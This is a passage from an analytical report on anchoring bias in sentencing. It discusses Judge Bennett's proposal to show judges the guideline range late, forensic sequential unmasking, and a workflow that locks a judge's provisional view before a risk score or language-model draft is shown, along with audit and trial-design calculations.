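| What the judge must do with it | calculate it correctly and consider it | nothing, though she may consider it |
| Whether it may determine severity | it may guide the length, but isn't binding | no |
| When it comes in | at the start | the court set no order |

Under federal law, an effect that psychologists might call anchoring is thus partly intentional. In a 2013 opinion, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that judges have to use the range to keep sentences consistent, but that they err if they give it too much weight just because its numbers came first.

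### Judge Bennett's proposal

Bennett (2014), a federal trial judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, suggests reducing that error by moving the guideline range to the end of the presentence report. In *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing*, he points out that these reports give the range near the beginning, before most of the information about the defendant's life.

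Under his proposal, the judge first reads about the offense and the defendant, considers the statutory factors other than the guidelines, and writes down a preliminary sentencing range. She then looks at the guideline range and adjusts her own according to how much weight she thinks the guidelines deserve. All this happens before the hearing. At the hearing, she settles any disputes about the calculation, listens to both sides and the defendant, and then passes sentence.

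Bennett would also show the judge other figures, such as average sentences for the offense, how often judges depart from the guidelines, and reoffending rates for people with similar records. The judge would see these after writing her preliminary range but before seeing the guideline range, so that the guideline range anchors her less. Reoffending rates are close to what a risk score provides, so the proposal would delay that kind of information too.

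One factor the judge must consider is whether her sentence would create unjustified differences between similar defendants. She can't judge this well without knowing what other defendants received, and she sees the averages only after setting her preliminary range. That range can therefore reflect what she thinks this defendant deserves, but not a full assessment under the statute.

### Whether *Gall* and *Peugh* allow it

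Bennett argues that his proposal needs no change in the law. Under *Gall*, judges should begin "all sentencing proceedings" with the guideline range, but he takes "proceedings" to mean the hearing, not the judge's private preparation. The procedural rule on presentence reports lists the guideline calculation first, but he says the rule doesn't require judges to read that calculation first.

Others have read *Gall* more strictly. Anne Traum, a law professor, also wanted judges to consider the guidelines later, partway through their analysis of the statutory factors. But she concluded that the Supreme Court's decisions didn't allow it.

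*Peugh* supports her reading more than *Gall* does. It quotes a footnote from *Gall* saying that judges "must begin their analysis with the Guidelines" and keep them in mind throughout. Writing down a preliminary sentence looks like analysis, even if the judge does it alone in her office. In *Molina-Martinez v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the guidelines enter the process long before sentencing, when the probation office calculates the range for the presentence report. That makes it harder to treat the judge's preparation as separate from her analysis.

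But *Gall* concerned how appeals courts should review sentences, and *Peugh* concerned harsher guidelines adopted after a crime. Neither was about how judges read a file. A judge who followed the proposal would still calculate the range correctly at the start of the hearing, hear both sides and explain any departure, so she would commit none of the procedural errors that *Gall* lists. The better reading is probably that she may form a view first, provided she treats it as tentative and gives the range real consideration afterwards. If she announced in court that she had already chosen 18 months and was checking the range as a formality, her sentence would be much easier to challenge.

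Another difficulty is that, under *Gall*, judges weigh the statutory factors after both sides have argued, whereas this proposal has them do it before the hearing. Writing down a figure that early could make a judge less open to what the defendant says. Bennett is confident that most judges already have a tentative sentence in mind before the hearing, so his proposal would mainly change what they had seen when they chose it.

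### The manual since November 2025

The guidelines manual used to set out three steps. The judge calculated the range, considered whether the manual's own rules supported a departure from it, and then applied the section 3553(a) factors. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that courts had increasingly focused on the third step, which allows them to consider a wider range of information about the defendant.

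On November 1, 2025, the commission removed the middle step. According to Ifrah Law's *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines*, judges now calculate the range as the "starting point and initial benchmark" and then consider the statutory factors. The quoted phrase comes from *Gall*, so the amendment still puts the range first, and the proposal would have to work around that order.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission intended the change to leave outcomes the same. Judges can still use facts that once justified a departure, but they now do so under the statute. The new process has fewer separate rules for judges to apply after they calculate the range, but it doesn't require them to consider the defendant's character before they see the range.

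More changes will take effect on November 1, 2026, unless Congress blocks them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) describes one of them as part of a multi-year effort to simplify the manual. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, counts seven amendments, on subjects including drug offenses, cases with several counts and sentencing options. None of the subjects he lists concerns the order in which judges should form a view.

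### Consistency and the case for guidelines first

The strongest reason to start with the range is that judges sentence differently. In *Hughes v. United States*, the Supreme Court described uniform sentencing as a principal purpose of the guidelines. If every judge starts with the same range for the same offense and record, a defendant's sentence should depend less on which judge hears the case.

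Suppose two judges, deciding on their own, would sentence the same burglar to 12 months and 48 months. The guidelines recommend 18 to 24 months, so the midpoint is 21. If each judge moves 37% of the way toward the midpoint, their sentences become about 15 and 38 months, and the gap falls from 36 months to about 23. If seeing the range first makes them move 56% of the way, the gap falls to about 16 months. Stronger anchoring makes the sentences more alike, whether or not the judges know it is happening.

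Anchoring to the guidelines range improves sentences only if the range is sound. Peugh's fraud carried a range of 37 to 46 months under one edition of the guidelines and 70 to 87 under another. Judges anchored to the second range would agree with one another but impose much longer sentences than judges anchored to the first. Studies of real cases have found that a mistake in calculating the range can also lengthen a sentence.

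People also disagree about how well founded the ranges are. *Gall* calls the guidelines the product of careful study of thousands of sentencing decisions. Bennett quotes another federal judge, John Gleeson, who wrote that the guidelines for drug trafficking "are not based on empirical data and national experience." In a 2010 survey, 71% of federal trial judges disagreed with one of the rules on child pornography sentences, and 84% disagreed with counting conduct that a jury had acquitted the defendant of.

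After the guidelines became advisory, sentences mostly stayed close to them. In the 2011 fiscal year, judges sentenced 1.9% of defendants above the guideline range and 18.6% below it without a request from the government. Bennett thinks anchoring is the main reason sentences stayed close, since so many judges dislike the guidelines.

The figures don't show that anchoring keeps sentences close to the range, because other factors would keep them there even if anchoring had no effect. Some judges agree with the range in most cases, and others follow it so that defendants receive similar treatment. A judge who departs from the range also has to justify doing so, while an appeals court may presume that a sentence within it is reasonable.

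Comparing a judge's preliminary and final sentences wouldn't show whether she gave the range too much weight. If she writes 20 months, sees a range of 30 to 37 and settles on 27, she may have anchored on those numbers, or she may have learned that other courts treat the offense more seriously than she had realized.

Her first figure may not be fully independent of the guidelines either. About three-quarters of the federal trial judges sitting in 2014 had joined the bench after the guidelines took effect in 1987. A judge who has used them for 20 years can probably guess the range from the charge and the criminal record. Hiding the range would do the most to keep her figure independent in unusual cases, where she can't guess it.

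Seeing the range later also may not weaken its influence. In the rearrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people who predicted first made final predictions closer to the tool's. If judges responded to guideline ranges in the same way, the proposal could make sentences more consistent while doing little to free judges from the guidelines. But the experiment tested laypeople using risk estimates, and judges might respond differently to a recommended sentence.

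### European rules on AI in court

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

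A program that withheld its suggested sentence until the judge had recorded a view might help meet this requirement, but Article 14 doesn't require one. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the act requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. It sets no comparable procedure for judges who use AI. The duties for high-risk systems used in court don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027.

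Guidance for courts mostly concerns who is responsible for the decision. The Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems says that professionals should be able to review the data behind a result and should not be bound by the result. The 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts include human oversight and decision-making among their principles. A judge could satisfy any of these principles by reading the AI's suggestion and then deciding for herself, or by deciding provisionally before she reads it.

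## Designing a sentencing workflow that records the judge's view first

If the law doesn't specify when judges see a risk score, as in Wisconsin, a court that wants them to form a view first has to design its own procedure. In outline, probation staff keep the score out of the presentence report, and the judge reads the case and records a provisional judgment. The court's software locks that entry and then shows the score. The judge keeps or revises her judgment, and an auditor later studies the records. Forensic laboratories already use a similar procedure, and their experience shows the uses and limits of locking the first entry.

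### Fingerprint examiners who document first

A fingerprint examiner compares an often smudged print from a crime scene with a clean print from a suspect. If she studies both together, the clean print can make her see details in the smudged one that aren't there. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, FBI examiners wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The first examiner marked seven points on the crime-scene print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's.

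Linear sequential unmasking is meant to prevent this kind of error by having the examiner document the crime-scene print before she sees the suspect's. She must record any later changes to this analysis, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, and the procedure limits which changes she may make. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in this order partly because of the Mayfield error. The same article argues that even relevant information can bias people, so the examiner should see the suspect's print late in the process. Similarly, a judge may need a risk score but doesn't need to see it first.

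In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) studied 170 practicing examiners using software that made them mark the details of a crime-scene print before seeing the print to compare it with. Each examiner marked 22 crime-scene prints. Unless they judged a print useless, they then saw the second print beside it and could revise their markings. Every examiner revised some markings, and they had added or deleted details in 90.3% of the comparisons they declared a match.

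The study's one false match stood out in the records because the examiner had added almost all the matching details after seeing the second print. If judges behave similarly, an auditor shouldn't treat a revision as a sign of error, but an unusually large one could identify a case worth rereading. One false match is weak evidence for this, though. The study also had no group that saw both prints at once, so it can't show that the fixed order prevents mistakes.

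Having to mark details may itself have changed the examiners' conclusions. When the two prints came from the same finger, examiners declared a match for 26% of the prints they had first considered good enough only to rule people out. In the team's earlier work, which didn't require markings, the rate was 1.8%. Filling in a form with a figure and reasons might likewise affect a judge's sentence, regardless of when she sees the score.

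### Experiments on the order of case information

Two preregistered experiments tested whether controlling the order protects people's final judgments, and neither found that it did.

In *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, scored a fictitious rapist on a simple statistical scale. They learned that the correct result was a below-average risk, with a 20% chance of any new offense within five years. Some also read facts that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for the victim. Participants then said whether their own assessment would be higher than the scale's, lower or the same.

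| When participants read the extra facts | Share who departed from the scale |
|---|---|
| never | 48% |
| before scoring him | 76% |
| after scoring him | 72% |

Almost everyone who departed from the scale rated the man as more dangerous. The data were about 7.5 times more likely if the order made no difference than if reading the extra facts later helped. When the researchers dropped the 76 people who had filled in the scale incorrectly, that ratio fell to 2.75, which is weak evidence that the order made no difference.

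Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the full procedure would leave out irrelevant facts. They also pointed out that experts in real cases don't learn the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychologists who assess offenders get little guidance on which facts to consider, so they often use irrelevant ones. Oberlader and Verschuere accept that their results may not apply to experts, and that they tested only the order, without asking people to document their changes.

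The experiment also reverses the order proposed for judges, since participants saw the statistical result first and the vivid facts later. They filled in a form but didn't commit to a view of their own before reading those facts, so the experiment doesn't test a locked provisional judgment. It does show that what people read later can outweigh an estimate they saw first.

In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 people scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged whether it was credible. Background information about the case didn't affect the four scores, but it strongly affected the overall judgment, whether people read it before or after scoring. Answers to narrow, well-defined questions may therefore be less prone to bias than an overall judgment such as a sentence.

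Experts also change judgments they have already made. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier conclusions after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

Few laboratories have tried such measures, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which describes a pilot in Costa Rica's questioned documents section. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, offer guidance on using an expanded version in casework. Stephens and Neal (2026), in *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, plan to have about 600 licensed evaluators use a digital version on mock cases. They will study how the evaluators rank information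 and how easy the toolkit is to use, so the study may not show whether the toolkit reduces bias.

The best-supported benefit for courts is therefore that the record lets others see how the judge's view changed after the score appeared, even if keeping the record doesn't improve the decision.

### Taking the score out of the report

This invented case is set in a state where judges may use a low risk score to divert someone from jail. A 44-year-old man has pleaded guilty to breaking into a closed shop. He has two convictions from his twenties and has been drinking heavily since he lost his job. The risk tool puts his chance of rearrest within three years at 35%, and the court counts anything below 50% as low risk.

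Deleting that number from the presentence report isn't enough, because a probation officer who has seen it may describe the man as "a good candidate for supervision", and the judge will guess roughly what the score was. The officer could write the report before calculating the score, or a colleague could calculate it. Either change takes staff time. If the officer also recommends a sentence, the recommendation belongs in the sealed part with the score, since it is in the same unit as the judge's decision and may influence her more than the score does.

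The defense needs the score well before the judge sees it. The man's lawyer might find that the tool has counted someone else's conviction, and the probation office or another judge could correct that mistake without telling the sentencing judge. But the sentencing judge has to hear any argument that the score deserves little weight, and she can do so only after she sees the score. Lawyers would have to put their comments on the score in a separate document so that their ordinary written arguments don't reveal it.

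Splitting the hearing would solve part of this problem. The judge would hear about the offense and the man's circumstances, record her provisional judgment during a short break, and then see the score and hear arguments about it. Her first view would then take account of what he said. But unless the court also postponed the prosecutor's sentencing demand, that demand could anchor her judgment. Recording her view before the hearing would avoid this, but she would have to choose a provisional sentence before the man had spoken.

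### What the judge writes down

The judge in this case records nine months in jail followed by two years of supervision. She then puts the chance of rearrest at 55% and her confidence at 3 out of 5. Her reasons are the damage to a small business, the earlier convictions and the drinking.

Recording both a judge's risk estimate and her provisional sentence is more informative than recording either alone. Recording only the estimate would take less time, and auditors could compare it directly with the tool's percentage, but it would miss any change in the weight she gives to risk. A provisional sentence reflects everything she weighed, but it can't show whether a later change came from her view of the risk or from the weight she gave it. Asking for the sentence first should keep the risk question from influencing the sentence, though nobody has tested this.

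Her initial reasons also make her later explanations easier to check. If she says she gave probation because the man's convictions were old, the auditor can see that she first counted those convictions against him. She may have a good reason for changing her mind, but she can't claim to have held that view all along.

The time needed to record a judge's view first depends on the form. Predicting first took online workers about eight seconds per case and physicians diagnosing patients about a minute. If it takes a judge five minutes, and the judge sentences 500 people a year, that adds about 42 hours, or roughly one working week. Recording the judge's view first in only a random fifth of cases would reduce this to about eight hours and still provide data for an audit, but the other defendants would lose whatever protection the procedure gives.

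A court shouldn't ask for a first entry only when the score is surprising, because the judge could then tell from the request that it is. It could safely limit the procedure to certain offenses, or to cases where both jail and probation are realistic. It could also collect a first entry in every case but show the score in only some. Noti and Chen trained a program to identify the cases where advice would be most useful. Their program used the person's own forecast, so the judge would still have to write down her estimate each time. Defendants might also object if a computer decided which judges received evidence in their favor.

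Once the judge submits her initial view, the software timestamps the entry and prevents her from overwriting it. She can still choose a different sentence after seeing the algorithm's advice. Forensic laboratories can restrict what an examiner changes after seeing the suspect's print, but a court can't restrict a judge this way because she has to impose the sentence she finally thinks is right.

### Showing the score and asking for reasons

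The screen now shows that, of every 100 people with this man's score, police arrested 35 again within three years and not the other 65. It also shows that the tool ranks about three in ten pairs of people in the wrong order. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača gave people similar facts about a tool's accuracy, their bail decisions didn't change, so the court shouldn't expect this information to make the judge more discerning, though it does help both lawyers argue about how much weight the score deserves.

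The judge sees that the tool lowered its estimate because of the man's age and the years since his last conviction. The tool has no information about his drinking. She changes her estimate to 45%, so her weight of advice is (45 − 55) ÷ (35 − 55) = 0.5. She replaces the jail term with three years of probation, including treatment for alcohol. She writes that she had given too much weight to old convictions, and that treatment addresses the main risk the tool missed.

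Courts often ask a judge for reasons only when she departs from the tool's advice, which gives her an incentive to agree with it. In this workflow, she explains her final decision whether or not she changed her initial view after seeing the advice. The form for her final decision starts blank, so neither her initial answer nor the tool's is the default.

Her record also creates a legal difficulty. It shows that she intended to jail the man before she saw the score, and that she didn't jail him after seeing it. A prosecutor who obtained it could argue that the score had decided the case, which *Loomis* forbids.

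If the parties can read every provisional entry, some judges will write vague ones or refuse to revise them. If only researchers can read them, a defendant can't use the best evidence that a faulty score lengthened his sentence. The worst arrangement would release entries only when the judge had changed her mind, since she could keep her entry secret by sticking to it. While courts are testing the procedure, keeping entries confidential would probably make them more honest. A permanent system should give both sides access after sentencing in every case, because the entry could show that a court had broken the rules on using scores.

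### When the advice is a language model's draft

If a language model instead drafts a proposed sentence with reasons, such as nine months in jail, the judge should record her own sentence before reading the draft. The workflow must also keep her entry out of the model's prompt. Otherwise the draft may repeat it, as GPT-4 often repeated physicians' diagnoses.

The court can't show an error rate for the draft, because no later event proves that nine months was the correct sentence. It could run the model several times on the same file and show the judge the range. If the drafts recommended six, nine and fourteen months, the judge would at least see that the first figure was partly due to chance, but three drafts recommending nine months could all share the same mistake. The court should keep the exact draft, the instructions and the model version so that the defense has a fixed record to contest.

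A model that summarizes the file creates a bigger problem. If its summary leaves out the man's lost job, the judge forms her supposedly independent view from facts the model selected. To avoid this, she would have to read the original documents before making her first entry, which would use up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

### How the first entry can lose its value

A busy judge might type 50% in every case and wait for the score. An auditor can find this easily, because the judge's entries will hardly vary with the defendants' records. A judge who enters a plausible number without thinking is harder to spot, although entries made seconds after she opens the file would be suspicious.

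A court can also look for leaks of the tool's score by comparing judges' first entries across probation officers. Suppose that, for similar defendants, first entries differ from the tool's estimate by an average of 19 points when one officer wrote the report and 9 points when another did. The second officer may be revealing the score.

A judge who has seen hundreds of scores will learn to anticipate the tool, and her first entries will move closer to its scores. She may have learned how common rearrest is, or she may now be guessing the score. To tell which, the auditor can compare people with the same score who were given probation. If police rearrested a larger share of those with high first entries than of those with low ones, her entries still contain information that the tool lacks. If there is no difference, they may add little to the score.

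A judge who is attached to her first entry would almost never revise it. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, even though they had already recorded their own estimates. But they had made those estimates at least two weeks earlier, and a judge who wrote "nine months in jail" ten minutes ago may defend it more firmly. A longer gap between the two steps might weaken her attachment, but the defendant would wait longer for his sentence.

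### An audit when some outcomes are missing

To judge whether revisions were good, the auditor needs to know what defendants did afterwards. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate the selective label problem, which also affects sentencing. The auditor can find out what people did after leaving jail, but not what they would have done on probation.

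Suppose a court has 1,000 cases in which judges choose between jail and probation based on risk alone. The judges' first assessment differs from the tool's in 300 of these cases.

| Judge's first view | Tool | Final decision | People | Rearrested | Mistake that could be in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high risk | low risk | probation | 36 | 9 | over-reliance: following a wrong "low" |
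| high risk | low risk | jail | 144 | unknown | under-reliance: rejecting a correct "low" |
| low risk | high risk | jail | 60 | unknown | over-reliance: following a wrong "high" |
| low risk | high risk | probation | 60 | 30 | under-reliance: rejecting a correct "high" |

The man who broke into the shop belongs in the first row. Without the provisional entries, the auditor couldn't distinguish him from people whom both the judge and the tool had rated low risk from the start.

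Calculating the switch rates doesn't require data on case outcomes. Judges followed the tool in 36 of 180 cases (20%) when it was more lenient than their initial view, and in 60 of 120 (50%) when it was harsher. A gap like this is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove the judges made a mistake, since the harsher advice may have been better.

The known outcomes show 9 errors from following the tool and 30 from rejecting it. These counts don't establish that judges should follow the tool more, because the auditor can see only the mistakes that put someone on probation who was then rearrested. All 60 people in the third row and all 144 in the second might have avoided rearrest if given probation. Over-reliance therefore accounts for between 9 and 69 errors, and under-reliance for between 30 and 174.

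Narrowing these ranges requires assumptions. Half of the people whom judges released against harsh advice were rearrested. If the 60 people jailed on similar advice carried the same risk, 30 of them would not have been rearrested if released, and over-reliance would total 39 errors. But the judges may have used unrecorded information to jail the more dangerous people. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the example of a defendant's manner in court and tests how much such hidden facts could change estimates. If hidden facts doubled the jailed group's odds of rearrest, 20 of the 60 would not have been rearrested, and if they halved the odds, 40 would not have been. Total over-reliance would then lie between 29 and 49 errors.

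Differences in leniency between judges provide another check. Angelova and colleagues used them to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on the same differences. This approach requires many cases and can't estimate outcomes for people whom every judge would jail.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds a similar limit when it compares algorithms with human decisions. If judges act on facts missing from the data, the comparison gives only a range of possible answers, and only for some ways of counting errors. A single answer requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, release was unrelated to their risk. The locked entry could make that assumption more believable, because it adds the judge's estimate and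 reasons to the data. Missing facts would then matter only if her entry didn't reflect them.

### Sending disagreements to a second judge

When the first judge disagrees with the tool, the court could send the case to a second judge who hasn't seen the score, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, rather than ask the first judge to reconsider. In the audit example, that would mean 300 extra readings, or almost eight working weeks at an hour each.

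From around 1960, federal judges in Chicago, Detroit and Brooklyn tried a related idea, meeting in sentencing councils to discuss cases before one of them passed sentence. *Sentencing Councils* (1975) found that the councils in Chicago and Brooklyn removed about 10% of the disparity in the cases they heard. It also suggested that disparity would fall further if the sentencing judge had to adopt the median of the recommended sentences. If three judges recommended 6, 12 and 30 months, the defendant would get 12, and the most severe judge couldn't raise the sentence by recommending 40.

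The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) found less encouraging results. It compared sentences before and after the councils began, using 8,520 cases from the three courts and from Philadelphia, which had no council. Disparity fell in 7 of 30 combinations of court, crime and type of sentence, rose in 8 and didn't change in 15. Six of the 8 increases were in Brooklyn, where disparity didn't fall in any combination.

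The two studies measured different things, so both can be right about Brooklyn. Talking about a case may have brought the judges closer on that case, even though the court's sentences became less consistent over the years. The 1981 researchers suggest that hearing colleagues' views without much discussion made the judges more aware of their differences. Brooklyn's councils handled many cases quickly and showed little concern for agreement. Their judges also saw the probation office's recommendations only during the meeting, whereas judges in the other courts received them beforehand. This resembles withholding advice until judges have formed a view, but the courts differed in too many other ways to blame the timing. The researchers call their findings tentative because there were so few councils.

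A second judge would be most useful when she could change the result, such as in a choice between jail and probation. When the disagreement is over a few months in the length of a sentence, a second opinion would cost a lot and nobody could check whether it had improved the sentence.

### A trial that randomizes judges

A court system could test the workflow by randomly assigning some judges to record their prediction before seeing the score and others to see the score first. Both groups would receive the same scores and record the same final figures. Randomly assigning cases instead would require fewer judges, but a judge who writes down her own estimate first in some cases may also form one in her head when the score comes first. The mix of cases can also affect how much judges rely on the tool. In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the tool less as it rates more people high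 risk, because she can't act on every such rating. Comparing judges within the same courthouse would help balance such conditions between the two groups.

Suppose the final yes-or-no view of risk matches the tool's in 70% of cases in one group and 77% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the number of cases needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.77 × 0.23 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.77 − 0.70)² ≈ 620

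If the real difference were four points, from 70% to 74%, each group would need almost 2,000 cases.

These figures apply only if every case is independent, but decisions by the same judge resemble one another. Researchers therefore multiply the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per judge and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between judges. The table shows how many judges each group would need for the seven-point difference.

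| ρ | Judges per group, 50 cases each | Judges per group, 200 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 43 | 34 |
| 0.10 | 74 | 65 |

Quadrupling the cases per judge reduces the number of judges needed by only nine when ρ is 0.05 or more. The trial would therefore need many judges, probably from several courts, whereas the Dane County trial had one judge. Measuring how often each judge agreed with the tool before the trial would somewhat reduce the number of judges needed.

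*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a model in which people with less experience, or less information about a case, depend more on recommendations. The researchers should therefore split both the new judges and the experienced judges evenly between the groups. They could also check whether the order matters more for new judges, although a trial of this size would detect only a large difference.

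How often judges agree with the tool can show whether predicting first changes their behavior, but not whether defendants are better off. Because the researchers can't put false scores in real files, they could give every judge in the trial 20 closed cases with known outcomes, tell her that some of the scores are wrong, and see whether judges who predict first resist the errors better. Judges might be more careful in an exercise than on a busy day in court. The researchers would still need real sentences to see whether predicting first changes how many people go to jail and for how long.

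A third group could record a provisional judgment, reread the file and decide again before seeing any score. This would show how much judges change their decisions after a second look without advice, which the experiments on rearrest couldn't show. If these judges revised as much as the prediction-first group, the court could get some of the benefit by giving judges time to reconsider, without buying a tool.
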